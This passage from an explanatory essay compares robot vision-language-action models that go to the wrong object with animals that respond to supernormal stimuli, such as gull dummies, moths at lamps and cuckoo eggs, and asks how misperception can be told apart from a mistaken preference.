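In the coffee task, the word affected the movement too strongly or in the wrong way. More often, the word has too little effect, and a familiar scene determines what the robot does. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave robots new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes and recorded which objects the gripper touched. π0.5 touched the object named in the instruction in 30.8 per cent of runs and the object from the scene's original task in 65.6 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in 4.7 per cent.

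The researchers then removed the original task's object from one group of scenes and kept the instructions the same. π0.5 touched the named object in 68.5 per cent of runs, up from 39.3 per cent. This resembles the test with the white mug on its own. Removing a competing object shouldn't help much if the robot has no usable signal of the named one, though having fewer objects also makes an accidental touch more likely. So in many of the runs where π0.5 missed the named object with the familiar one present, it had probably registered the named object but was drawn more strongly to the familiar one.

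Fang and colleagues reduced the problem by exaggerating the effect of the instruction. They calculated one movement with the instruction and another from vision alone, then used

a_new = a_vision + ω × (a_instruction − a_vision)

with ω = 1.5 for π0.5. When a separately trained network supplied the vision-only movement, the share of runs in which the robot touched the named object rose from 30.8 to 46.3 per cent. On the moved soup, strengthening the whole instruction had made π0.5 worse, because there the instruction itself led the arm to the old place. The remedy works when the scene carries the habit and the words carry the correct information. For GR00T-N1.6 in the coffee task, it would presumably drive the arm down even more reliably.

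*ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an even stronger effect of the scene in simulated robots trained on a different set of demonstrations. The researchers replayed each starting scene several times, asking for a different object each time. Ten trained models followed every instruction in only 3.9 per cent of the scenes, whereas picking objects at random would succeed in 16 per cent. An agent built on GPT-6, which controlled the robot through software tools, succeeded in 88 per cent, so the requests were clear enough to follow.

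This result is also below chance, but for a different reason than in the coffee task. In 68 per cent of the scenes, the models moved the same object first whatever the instruction. A robot that does this is always right when the instruction names that object, but it can never follow the whole set of instructions. GR00T-N1.6 was wrong on both colour words, which always moving the same object first can't explain.

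In the same study, Li and colleagues compared the arm's first movements when it was asked for a red block and when it was asked for a blue one. The colour word clearly changed the movement in nine of twelve models. The researchers then swapped the blocks and the colour word together, so that the requested block stayed in the same place. A robot that went by colour should move as before. Only LingBot-VA fully did so, and π0.5 did so partly. In most of the others, the word changed the movement in a way unrelated to where the named block was.

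One of the models, Motus, also predicts a video of what will happen next, which shows where the arm is heading before it gets there. In all 77 predictions clear enough to read, the predicted target matched the object the arm later touched. The target was the wrong object in 46 of them, so these errors were not slips of the gripper. But we can't tell from the video whether Motus mistook the wrong object for the requested one. Li and colleagues accept this limit for their whole benchmark.

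### Which words change the movement

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later version of Nvidia's model. They altered instructions by substituting synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left", naming objects that were not in the scene, or deleting the whole text. They then used activation patching. They ran the model on an altered instruction, restored one layer's activity to what it had been under the original instruction, and measured

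effect of the layer = error after restoring it − error with the altered instruction

The error here is the difference between the model's prediction and the demonstrated movement. A large effect means the layer carries information from the instruction that matters for the movement. The researchers also used a faster approximation, attribution patching, to cover all the layers.

Reversing directions in the instruction had some of the largest effects, especially in early layers. Naming an absent object made little difference, and in GR00T N1.7 it had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the original object. These results fit the coffee task, where the earlier GR00T followed "top" and "bottom" perfectly but not "red" and "blue". Words that directly indicate where the arm should go seem to have more influence than words the model must first match to an object.

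However, even a robot with perfect understanding might show part of this difference. Changing "the left plate" to "the right plate" changes the correct movement, so the prediction should change too. When the requested object is absent, no movement is correct, and one possible response is to carry on with the usual task. A fairer comparison would replace the object's name with that of another object in the scene.

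The results for π0.5 are also less certain than those for GR00T N1.7. The approximate and exact effects had a correlation of 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5, where they had opposite signs for reversed directions. Wulff and Cangelosi also compared every prediction with the original demonstration and did not have the robots carry out the altered instructions. Their study therefore shows that a word influences the movement, but not that the robot responds to it correctly.

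A test of actual movements gives reason for caution. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) added corrections, such as which way to move, to robots' instructions after failed attempts. Across five types of model, the robots moved in the stated direction in about 53 per cent of episodes, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. When three of the models retried failed attempts, they succeeded 12.8 per cent of the time with a helpful correction and 11.8 per cent with the correction reversed. Retrying with only different random noise succeeded 28.2 per cent of the time.

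Most of these models differ from the ones that Wulff and Cangelosi studied, so the results don't contradict each other. But a model can react strongly to "left" internally without moving the arm left. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training data, in which a single instruction covers a whole episode while the arm moves in many directions. When they retrained the models on the same demonstrations with descriptions of each stage of the movement, the share of episodes in which the robot followed the stated direction rose to about 84 per cent.

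### How error labels classify a wrong object

Benchmarks for agents in physical or simulated spaces often sort failures into types, but they disagree on how to classify choosing the wrong object. *EmbodiedBench* (2025) examined 110 failed episodes of GPT-4o, now an old model. In robot-arm tasks, planning errors made up 44 per cent of failures and perception errors 33 per cent, with wrong recognition alone accounting for 22 per cent. In household tasks requiring only high-level commands, perception errors made up 4 per cent, planning errors 55 per cent and reasoning errors 41 per cent.

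Each of these categories corresponds to a stage of the agent's work. *ERA* (2025), which uses the same three types, defines a perception error as an incorrect description of the current state. GR00T-N1.6, like the mug robot, produces no description that could be checked.

Other schemes have several categories that could plausibly fit the robot's error of grasping the blue object when asked for red. *OceanGym* (2025), a test for underwater agents, counts incorrect identification of a target as a recognition error. *SpatialMem* (2026) lists "wrong recognition" under perception and memory but "wrong goal/room" under planning. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), which covers language-model agents rather than robots, has a separate category for misinterpreting what the user wants.

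The choice of label affects what developers do next. If they call the failure a recognition error, they may try a better camera or vision encoder, which would probably not help GR00T-N1.6 much in the coffee task. If they call it a goal misinterpretation, they may train the model with red objects in both positions, so that "red" can no longer mean "move down". An evaluator choosing between the labels could at least test first whether the model's frozen vision and language parts can identify the red object.

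## Gull chicks, eggs and dummies: goals that evolution tied to a cue

Animals also use cues to pick their targets, often without any training. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow beak, and the parent brings up food. Biologists call the patch a sign stimulus, a simple feature that is enough to trigger an instinctive response. A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated dummy that triggers the response more strongly than the natural object does. Nobody designed or instructed the chick, so its intended target is whatever made the response useful to its ancestors, in this case a parent with food. A cardboard beak presents the cue without the parent, which makes it a conflict test.

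### The red patch and the hawk silhouette

In 1947, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard gull heads whose yellow beaks had patches in various colours and positions. According to John Whitfield in *Nature* in 2009, most researchers at the time thought that learning was all-important, while Tinbergen argued that animals are born with instincts already adapted to their world. In the original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than a red one, though later writers often cite the experiment as showing that chicks prefer red.

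Tinbergen later blamed his method, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted the results to allow for this. He also came to describe an experiment he never carried out, in which every model appeared equally often. Machteld (2013), a former student of the biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts that ten Cate noticed the discrepancies in the old data sheets and that students on his course suggested repeating the work.

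Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran both versions of the experiment in *Tinbergen revisited*. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the others, it again failed to come first, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. When they showed all the models equally often, the red-patched one came first and the order of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen's correction was about right, although he had no experiment to support it. But a chick's ranking of dummies evidently depends on what it has recently seen, so we can't infer a fixed goal directly from its pecking rates.

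Repeated exposure also complicates another classic result. In 1937, Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz moved a flat silhouette over young birds. It looked like a hawk, with a short neck and a long tail, when it moved in one direction, and like a goose when it moved in the other. Tinbergen reported that the short neck frightened young ducks, geese and fowl, but Lorenz thought the shape mattered only to turkeys.

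Other researchers then failed to reproduce the effect in chickens and ducklings. In 1961, Wolfgang Schleidt tested turkeys raised in a windowless room. His results suggested that birds start out afraid of any shape overhead and gradually get used to the ones they see often. Wild birds see many more geese than hawks, so they could end up fearing hawks without an inborn picture of one. Some studies from the 1980s found that the heart rates of inexperienced ducklings and chicks varied more under a hawk shape than under a goose shape. The shape may therefore have a small inborn effect, but the main cue may be unfamiliarity rather than a short neck.

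### A rod that beats a head

Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported in 1950 that, of the dummies they tested, gull chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looked nothing like a gull. They published no statistical test, but Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, confirmed the result in a closely related species. She gave 31 incubator-hatched chicks, on average about a day old, 30 seconds with each dummy. They pecked an average of 21.7 times at the rod and 17.1 times at a flat model of an adult's head. In another experiment, chicks pecked about as often at such flat models as at real heads, so the model was a fair substitute for a parent.

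Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod might resemble a parent's bill seen from below, which makes the red spot look long and narrow. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of the head as seen from below, which got 16.2 pecks, no more than the side view.

She then took the ordinary head and gave it one feature of the rod at a time.

| Dummy | Pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.41 |
| Head with a thinner bill | 10.50 |
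| Head with a longer bill | 11.05 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.94 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.09 |
| Red rod with three white stripes | 20.91 |

The stripes had the largest effect, although no gull in this group has white stripes on its bill. The separate gains from the four features add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's total gain of 10.5. Biologists call this additive effect of cues heterogeneous summation.

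In another series, Ross-Smith removed one feature at a time from the combination, and pecking fell less than the sum predicted. Most of the dummies still got nearly as many pecks as the rod, and even the ordinary head got 20.09, almost twice its earlier score. She suggests that the chicks in this series met so many attractive dummies that they pecked more at everything. They may also have been pecking almost as fast as a day-old chick can.

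### Eggs larger than a gull lays

Adult gulls also respond to dummies. If an egg lies just outside the nest, a gull will often roll it back in. Gerard Baerends, a former student of Tinbergen's, used this response to study how gulls recognize eggs. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about 200 dummies and took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Ruwet's *L'univers du goéland argenté* (1999) describes how Baerends's group worked on herring gulls for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974 and offered them dummies in pairs.

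Baerends and Drent published the results in *The Herring Gull and its Egg* (1982). The dummies ranged from half to twice the length of a normal egg, and gulls were generally more likely to retrieve the larger ones. They also had a weaker preference for the normal size, which Baerends and Drent attributed to fear of the biggest dummies. Gulls preferred egg-shaped dummies but also retrieved and sat on cylinders and prisms.

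Gulls preferred green dummies to brown ones, although brown is closer to the usual colour of their eggs, and they liked red least. They also preferred many small, dark speckles on a light background. Each of these features seemed to add to a dummy's attraction independently. When the researchers combined them in a green, densely speckled dummy one and a half times the size of a normal egg, the gulls clearly preferred it to real eggs.

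Gulls gave up incubating when the dummies had the worst colours, so the university's account goes too far in saying that colour and dots hardly interested them and that shape and size were what mattered. Dummies that imitated ordinary eggs also did less well than real ones, and Delius complains that the book doesn't adequately explain this. The gulls must have been responding to something the imitations lacked.

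Some gulls adopt dummy eggs that no researcher gave them. *Foreign Objects in Bird Nests* (Conover, 1985) reports that up to about a tenth of ring-billed gull nests in pebbly colonies contained pebbles or other smooth, round objects. These objects were closer to real eggs in size and shape than pebbles picked at random from the ground nearby. When Conover put them outside the nest, the gulls rolled back 8 of 20 within about half a day, compared with 38 of 57 of their own eggs. He also took all the eggs from 23 nests. Four days later, gulls were still incubating 8 of the 11 nests with pebbles and none of the 12 empty ones.

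Conover considers whether gulls mistake the pebbles for eggs, or recognize them as foreign but benefit from them because a fuller nest encourages steady incubation. The second explanation fits the finding that pebbles were more common in nests with one or two eggs than in nests with three. But it doesn't explain why some gulls sat on pebbles alone, or why pebbles were nearly absent from sandy colonies, where gulls could have fetched them from farther away. Conover favours the first explanation, but his retrieval figures support it less than he suggests. The difference between 40 and 67 per cent wasn't statistically significant, but with only 20 pebbles, that doesn't show that gulls treat pebbles and eggs alike.

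He also explains why natural selection might tolerate such mistakes. Sheltering a pebble costs a gull little, while leaving an egg outside costs it a chick. If losing an egg costs B and sheltering a pebble costs C, the gull should retrieve any object whose chance p of being an egg satisfies

p > C / (B + C)

If losing an egg harms a gull 50 times as much as rolling in a pebble, the gull should roll in anything with more than about a 2 per cent chance of being an egg. This explains why a gull would accept a doubtful object, but not why it would prefer a dummy to an egg.

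### Why an exaggerated dummy can win

Part of the answer is that responses often keep getting stronger when a stimulus exceeds its natural range. A gull that retrieves larger objects more readily will usually do well, because a stray egg is larger than most pebbles and no bird in the colony lays giant eggs. Selection therefore can't correct the response to objects gulls never encounter. Ross-Smith reviews simulations in which simple neural networks developed such preferences as a by-product. The preferences showed only when a network received a stimulus outside the range it had adapted to.

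The rise need not continue indefinitely. When Ross-Smith varied the thickness of the rod, pecking peaked at about 3 to 4.5 millimetres and declined for thicker rods. With the eggs, fear seems to have limited the gulls' response.

Because the effects of separate cues add up, even in combinations that no egg has ever had, it is easy to build a dummy that gulls prefer to a real egg. A real egg is moderate in size, moderately speckled and brownish, whereas a dummy can have the most attractive size, speckling and colour at once.

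Learning can also push a preference beyond the natural object, an effect called peak shift. An animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and that a similar one does not. Its strongest response then moves away from the unrewarded stimulus, past the rewarded one. To see how this could happen, suppose that an animal gets food for choosing objects 6 centimetres long and nothing for choosing 5-centimetre ones. Each lesson spreads to similar lengths x, the first as attraction and the second as a weaker reluctance:

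response = exp(−(x − 6)² / 2) − ½ exp(−(x − 5)² / 2)

The resulting response is strongest at about 6.3 centimetres, a length the animal never encountered in training, because the reluctance reduces the response to 6 centimetres more than the response to slightly longer objects.

Peak shift can't explain why incubator chicks peck at the rod, since they had no parents to learn from. It might contribute to the preferences of adult gulls, which have handled eggs before. Gulls that had to sit on odd dummies later preferred to retrieve dummies of that kind, unless this went against a strong spontaneous preference. Ross-Smith notes that some researchers consider supernormal responses and peak shift essentially the same, because in both an animal extends an existing response to a new stimulus.

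### Does the gull want an egg?

Suppose a herring gull has a real egg and the large green dummy outside its nest, and rolls in the dummy. It can see the egg, and gulls retrieve their own eggs often enough, so it chose the dummy over the intended target. It seems to follow that the gull wants size and speckles, and that real eggs attract it only because they have some of each. The egg would then be an ignored target, or at least an outweighed one, like the cheese that the maze agent registered and passed by.

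But a gull that wanted only eggs could make the same choice. Suppose it has an internal detector whose signal stands for "egg" and gets stronger with size. If the gull goes to whatever the detector rates as most likely to be an egg, it will go to the dummy. In that case, the gull has the right goal but mistakes the dummy for an egg.

Such a detector can even be a fairly sensible one. Conover gives an average length of 5.85 centimetres for ring-billed gull eggs and 4.77 for the pebbles around the nests. Imagine a gull that judges by length alone, in a place where stray eggs and pebbles are equally common and both vary around their averages by a standard deviation s. The odds that an object of length x is an egg are then given by

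log(odds) = (5.85 − 4.77) × (x − 5.31) / s²

where 5.31 is the midpoint between the averages. If s is 1 centimetre, an egg of average length gets odds of about 1.8 to 1, or 64 per cent confidence. An object half as long again gets about 42 to 1, or 98 per cent. The dummy looks more like an egg than the egg does, because it looks even less like a pebble.

The reply depends heavily on the assumption that eggs and pebbles vary equally in size. Real eggs vary much less than pebbles, and a detector that took account of this would be less likely to accept an object far larger than any egg. The reply therefore works only if the detector is crude. That isn't a serious objection, since there would have been little selection pressure for a better one.

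The way gulls add up cues is also consistent with both misperceiving and wanting the wrong thing. If size, colour and speckling are independent evidence that an object is an egg, a gull trying to detect eggs should add up their contributions to the log odds. A gull that simply liked each feature would add up their attractions in the same way. If the two gulls used the same weights, they would make the same choice between any two objects.

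Alternatively, the gull may take both objects for eggs and prefer the larger. Ross-Smith cites evidence that chicks from larger eggs are bigger and in better condition, so a preference for large eggs could be useful. In that case, the gull's only mistake would be taking the dummy for an egg.

### Looking at other responses

We can separate these explanations by looking at what else the animal does with the dummy. If the striped rod gives a gull chick a stronger impression of "parent", it should also strengthen the chick's other responses to parents. Conover and Miller found the opposite in 1981. Ross-Smith reports that their chicks peeped at models that resembled real heads but were relatively silent with the rods, even while pecking at them vigorously.

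A parent detector that simply responded more strongly can't easily explain this. Conover and Miller concluded that the chicks took the rods for food. Ross-Smith found some support for this, since chicks tended to choose food that was red, thin or striped, and parents on the island where she worked feed young chicks reddish, segmented worms. The chicks may therefore be mistaking the rod for a worm rather than for a parent. But she could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works, in which case the rod triggers pecking without representing anything in particular.

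For eggs, the evidence from other responses is mixed. Baerends and Drent compared incubation with other kinds of behaviour and found that the features gulls prefer in an egg are largely specific to incubation, which gives no sign of a general egg detector shared by many responses. But Stanford University's *Empty Shells* describes gulls that incubated dummy eggs in unnatural colours, including black, and then preferentially removed dummy shells of the same colour from the nest. What they had learned about the look of their eggs affected a response with a different purpose, which a mere liking for sitting on black objects would not predict.

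Another test would vary how certain the gull already is that an object is an egg. If the gull uses size only as evidence that the object is an egg, size should matter less when other evidence is strong, for example when the gull has just watched the object roll out of its own nest. If the gull wants size for its own sake, size should matter just as much. The researchers would need to avoid conditions where the gull almost always or almost never chooses the larger object, or they would face the same difficulty as with Ross-Smith's fast-pecking chicks.

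### After the animal has touched the dummy

An animal also learns more about a dummy by handling it, and what it does next can show whether that information matters. Black-headed gulls, for example, carry the empty shell away after a chick hatches. *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull* (1962) reports that predators find eggs more easily when a shell lies beside them. The gulls will remove a wide range of objects, most readily khaki or white ones. If we considered only how they respond to an object's appearance, their goal might seem to be getting rid of pale things.

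But a shell with a chick still in it can look much like an empty one. To test whether gulls can tell them apart, an experimenter put lead into empty shells to make them as heavy as a chick. Gulls that started to pick up one of these shells stopped immediately, and they removed none. So the look of the shell starts the response, but weight can stop it. Weight is also only a cue, since the lead fooled the gulls into leaving shells that held no chick. Still, colour and weight together distinguish empty shells much better than colour alone, so it is more reasonable to say that the gull is after empty shells and uses both cues to judge them.

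Some animals show no such change. Male jewel beetles (*Julodimorpha bakewelli*) fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the larger, flightless females. In September 1981, near Dongara in Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, as Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* recounts. The bottles were brown and studded with small glass bumps, and the beetles themselves are a glossy golden brown.

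Gwynne and Rentz then laid four bottles on open ground. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), two attracted beetles within half an hour. In all, six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. One male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

This test offered the beetles no females, so it doesn't show that they prefer bottles to females, as people often claim. It shows that a bottle is enough to trigger mating attempts and that males don't give up quickly. Gwynne and Rentz described the males as mistaking the bottles for females. That may be right, but the males' persistence doesn't show whether they made that mistake or wanted bottles. A male would stay if he was after a shiny brown surface, because he had found one. He would also stay if he was after a female and couldn't tell by touch that the bottle wasn't one, or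 if he was after a female and only a completed mating could end the attempt.

A change after contact is therefore more informative than no change, but the contact has to give the animal a reason to change. Sitting on a dummy egg gives it very little reason, since a real egg also does nothing visible for weeks. A better experiment would make the large green dummies far too light, as with the shells but in the other direction, and let gulls roll in several of them. If the gulls then went back to choosing ordinary eggs over large dummies they had not yet touched, that would suggest they had treated size as a sign of an egg. But they might just have lost their liking for large size because it was no longer rewarding. To check, the researchers could put one of the dummies in the nest and see whether the gull still incubated it and turned it like an egg.

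## Insects at lamps and birds with cuckoo eggs: telling perception from preference

A gull that rolls a giant green dummy egg into its nest is going for the dummy, but it is less clear that a moth circling a porch lamp is going for the lamp. People have proposed that insects mistake lamps for the moon or for gaps in the foliage, that the heat attracts them, or that the glare blinds them. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) tested these ideas in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* by recording flights in three dimensions, and found that insects near a lamp mostly don't head towards it.

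### Backs to the light

In Costa Rica, the researchers filmed wild insects with two synchronized high-speed cameras, under infrared light that the insects presumably couldn't see. Around ultraviolet lamps, the insects circled, climbed steeply until they stalled, or flipped upside down above the lamp and dived. Only 3 of 41 videos shot without a lamp showed any of these behaviors.

In the laboratory, researchers fixed a tiny frame with three reflective markers to the backs of moths and dragonflies to track which way each insect tilted as it flew in a tent two metres wide. Near a lamp, the insects mostly flew at right angles to the direction of the lamp, with their backs tilted towards it. On a scale from −1 (tilted directly away) to 1 (directly towards), the four kinds of insect averaged between 0.79 and 0.84. Dragonflies in the dark averaged 0.17.

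Most flying insects have a reflex, the dorsal light response, that keeps their backs towards the brightest part of their surroundings. In nature this is usually the sky, even at night, so the reflex keeps them upright. An insect's wings push it in a roughly fixed direction relative to its body, so tilting also steers it. If a lamp is to one side, the insect banks and curves around it. If the lamp is behind, the insect pitches up, climbs and loses speed. If the lamp is below, the insect turns over and dives.

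An insect that wanted to reach the lamp should fly towards it and have no reason to turn upside down on the way. Insects don't simply seek out bright surfaces either. When Fabian and colleagues shone an ultraviolet lamp onto a white sheet stretched overhead, insects flew along beneath the sheet without climbing to it. When the lit sheet lay on the ground, they tumbled and crashed.

In simulation, the reflex was enough to keep an insect near a lamp. The researchers ran 300 five-second flights with randomly chosen settings. Insects that tilted their backs towards the lamp stayed at about the same distance from it on average, while those without the reflex moved away at a median speed of 1.85 metres per second. Nothing in the simulation represented the lamp as a place to reach. As with the CoinRun agent that moved right, an observer could easily mistake the effect of a steering rule for an attempt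 to reach a destination.

The moon theory also explains circling without assuming that the insect wants the lamp. An insect that keeps the distant moon at a fixed angle flies straight, but one that does the same with a nearby lamp flies in a curve. Under this theory, though, the insect should always keep the lamp on the same side. Fabian and colleagues switched between two lamps while wild insects circled below. In 37 recordings the insect moved to the new lamp, and in 25 of these it reversed its direction of circling, which put the lamp on its other side. Most of the 37 were butterflies, but 9 of the 12 owlet moths also reversed.

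These insects therefore probably neither want the lamp nor mistake it for something else they want. They still make an error, because they treat the direction of the lamp as up. One could describe this as misperceiving which way is up, or as a reflex that only ever responded to brightness. Insects have other senses that help to stabilize flight, but Fabian and colleagues note that most of these measure how fast the body is rotating, not its angle to the ground. A tilted insect may therefore have no good signal of the true vertical to ignore. The true vertical would then be "unseen", even though the insect sees the lamp clearly.

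The reflex doesn't explain everything. Oleander hawkmoths flew level over the lamps in the laboratory, yet outdoor lamps catch them. Nobody knows why insects don't tilt towards a low moon. The recordings also cover only a few metres around the lamp, so they can't show what brings insects there. In an earlier experiment that Fabian and colleagues cite, only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a lamp ended their flight at it, which suggests that lamps mostly trap passing insects.

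Some insects may also be attracted to light in the ordinary sense. In *Dose–effects in behavioural responses of moths to light* (Jägerbrand, Andersson and Nilsson Tengelin, 2023), wax moths in a dark box walked on an LED lamp more often when it was brighter. A reflex that steers flight doesn't obviously explain why a moth would walk on the lamp.

### Recognizing a cuckoo egg and keeping it

A common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the cuckoo chick usually throws out all the host's eggs and young. Many hosts nevertheless keep the cuckoo egg. They may mistake it for one of their own, or they may recognize it as foreign but not act on that information.

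Rejection rates alone can't distinguish these possibilities, and biologists have often assumed that a bird that keeps an egg hasn't recognized it. In a 2007 study of cuckoo hosts, Csaba Moskát and Márk Hauber were among those who suggested that birds may recognize more eggs than they reject. Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020), in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*, list 15 studies that measured recognition separately from rejection, usually by filming whether the bird pecked, touched or inspected the eggs. Eight reported birds that recognized an egg and kept it.

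Soler, Ruiz-Raya and colleagues (2017), in *Relationships between egg-recognition and egg-ejection in a grasp-ejector species*, tested blackbirds, which remove eggs by grasping them in the beak. They added one painted egg to each of 85 nests and handled another 21 nests without adding an egg. The added eggs were the size of a sparrow's, a blackbird's or a quail's, and either resembled a blackbird's egg in colour or clearly differed from it. The researchers filmed each female for two hours and checked for five days whether the egg was still there.

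On their first visit, females touched the eggs 5.5 times on average when the added egg was the wrong colour, 2.4 times when it was the right colour, and 0.5 times when no egg was added. Soler and colleagues counted an added egg as recognized if the female made more touches than females did in 95 per cent of the nests without one. They then compared recognition with ejection.

| On the first visit | Ejected within five days | Still there after five days |
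|---|---|---|
| Female touched the egg more than usual | 25.4% | 17.5% |
| Female did not | 22.2% | 34.9% |

The birds in the 17.5 per cent apparently recognized the egg but kept it. Under the researchers' cut-off, ordinary touching would put at most about 5 per cent of nests in the top row, so it can't explain most of these cases. Some of the birds in the bottom right may also have recognized the egg, since nearly half of those that ejected it had not touched it more than usual on the first visit.

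Some blackbirds may have kept an egg because they couldn't lift it. Females touched large eggs about as often as small ones but ejected only one large egg. This would be a failure of capability, not necessarily of perception or preference. Rufous-tailed scrub robins are a better example in this respect. Soler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which these birds could easily grasp the foreign egg, but in 55 per cent of cases pecked it and left it in the nest.

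The evidence from great reed warblers is weaker. Moskát, Hauber and colleagues (2013), in *Foreign egg retention by avian hosts in repeated brood parasitism*, coloured the warblers' own eggs with a yellow highlighter. The birds rejected 26 to 53 per cent of these eggs when the experiment began at the end of laying, but hardly any when it began three days later. They accepted the yellow eggs in the later experiment whether or not they had seen yellow eggs before, so they had not simply learned to treat yellow eggs as their own.

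Moskát and colleagues concluded that the birds still recognized the late eggs, because females pecked at them in 4 of 8 filmed nests. But females also pecked in 3 of 8 nests with unaltered eggs. The average pecking rate was much higher with the late yellow eggs, but it varied greatly between nests and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The birds may have recognized the eggs and kept them, but these films aren't enough to establish that.

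### A threshold for rejecting eggs

A bird that removes every slightly odd egg will sometimes throw out its own, but if it tolerates more variation, it will keep more cuckoo eggs. In 1989, the biologist Hudson Kern Reeve modelled this choice as an acceptance threshold. The animal compares what it perceives with an internal template and rejects anything that differs by more than a certain amount. The best threshold depends on how often the animal meets each kind of object and how much harm each error does. For example, honeybees let more outsiders into the hive when nectar is plentiful and robbery does less harm.

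In their 2020 review, *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, including Reeve, found 45 papers that tested the models' predictions. About 80 per cent supported them. But in 43 per cent of the papers, the cues had changed as well as the threshold, so a change in behaviour may not have come from the threshold alone.

The template can change too. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe an experiment in which great reed warblers rejected more eggs that closely resembled their own after encountering an obviously foreign egg. The birds might have become stricter or learned to tell the eggs apart better. *Discordancy or template based recognition* (Moskát, Bán and colleagues, 2010) cites Moskát and Hauber's 2007 study in support of both a shifting threshold and an updated template.

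Signal detection theory gives a way to measure the two separately. Call it a hit when a bird rejects a foreign egg and a false alarm when it rejects one of its own. Suppose that each egg gives the bird an impression of foreignness. These impressions vary from egg to egg along a bell curve, and the curve for foreign eggs lies higher than the curve for the bird's own. The bird rejects an egg when the impression exceeds its threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to calculate the standard measures from the two rates:

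sensitivity: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

criterion: c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent, about −1 for 16 per cent and about −2 for 2.3 per cent. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves and measures how well the bird tells the eggs apart. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A higher criterion means the bird needs a stronger impression before it rejects an egg.

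| Imaginary bird | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 1 − (−1) = 2 | −½ (1 − 1) = 0 |
| B | 50% | 2.3% | 0 − (−2) = 2 | −½ (0 − 2) = 1 |

Birds A and B are equally good at telling foreign eggs from their own, but B is more cautious about rejecting eggs. B therefore keeps half of the foreign eggs while A keeps only about a sixth, which makes B look worse at recognizing them.

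### What the criterion includes

It would be convenient if sensitivity measured perception and the criterion measured preference. But the best criterion also depends on how common foreign eggs are. If p is the proportion of eggs that are foreign, a bird that keeps its expected losses as low as possible will have

c = (1 / d′) × ln [ (1 − p) / p × (cost of rejecting its own egg) / (cost of keeping a foreign one) ]

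For Bird B, the quantity in square brackets must be about 7.4. This could be because half of all eggs are foreign and losing an egg of its own is 7.4 times as bad as keeping a foreign one, or because the two errors are equally bad and only 12 per cent of eggs are foreign. In the first case the bird cares more about losing its own eggs, and in the second it expects fewer foreign ones, but it rejects the same eggs in both.

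This matters for the great reed warblers because Moskát and colleagues report that the risk of a cuckoo laying in the nest falls from about 30 per cent late in laying to 4 per cent early in incubation. Suppose, for simplicity, that a bird with a sensitivity of 2 treats these as the chances that a given egg is foreign, and that both errors are equally harmful. Its best hit rate then falls from 72 to 28 per cent, although its values and its ability to distinguish eggs are unchanged. Rejecting an egg by mistake probably also becomes more harmful during incubation, because the bird has less time to start again.

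Real birds don't always adjust to risk as the formula suggests. *Egg mimicry, not the sight of a common cuckoo, is the cue* reports that, at 70 filmed nests, great reed warblers that had seen a cuckoo were no more likely to reject its egg than those that hadn't. In Manna, Moskát and colleagues' *Multiple parasitism reduces egg rejection*, hosts became more tolerant when more of the clutch was foreign, which should have made them stricter. In *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, Yan, Wang and Liang (2025) found that the warblers accepted eggs from other members of their species even before laying any themselves. An egg that appears before a bird has laid can't be its own, so the warblers evidently weren't using all the information available.

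Sensitivity doesn't measure perception alone either, at least when researchers calculate it from rejections. Suppose Bird A can lift only half of the foreign eggs it tries to remove. Its hits fall from 84 to 42 per cent, and its calculated sensitivity falls from 2 to about 0.8, although it recognizes foreign eggs as well as before. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe thrushes that reject eggs for being browner, not for how much the eggs differ from the thrushes' own. Such a bird would have low calculated sensitivity for bluish foreign eggs even if it saw the difference clearly.

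A bird that rejects nothing is even harder to assess. With no hits and no false alarms, sensitivity could have any value, and the warblers rejected almost nothing during incubation. Researchers then need to measure another response, such as touching or pecking. Blackbirds touched their eggs unusually at 43 per cent of nests with a foreign egg and 5 per cent of nests without one. If we count the first as hits and the second as false alarms, their sensitivity is about 1.5. Warblers pecked at 4 of 8 nests with a foreign egg and 3 of 8 without, which gives a sensitivity of only 0.3.

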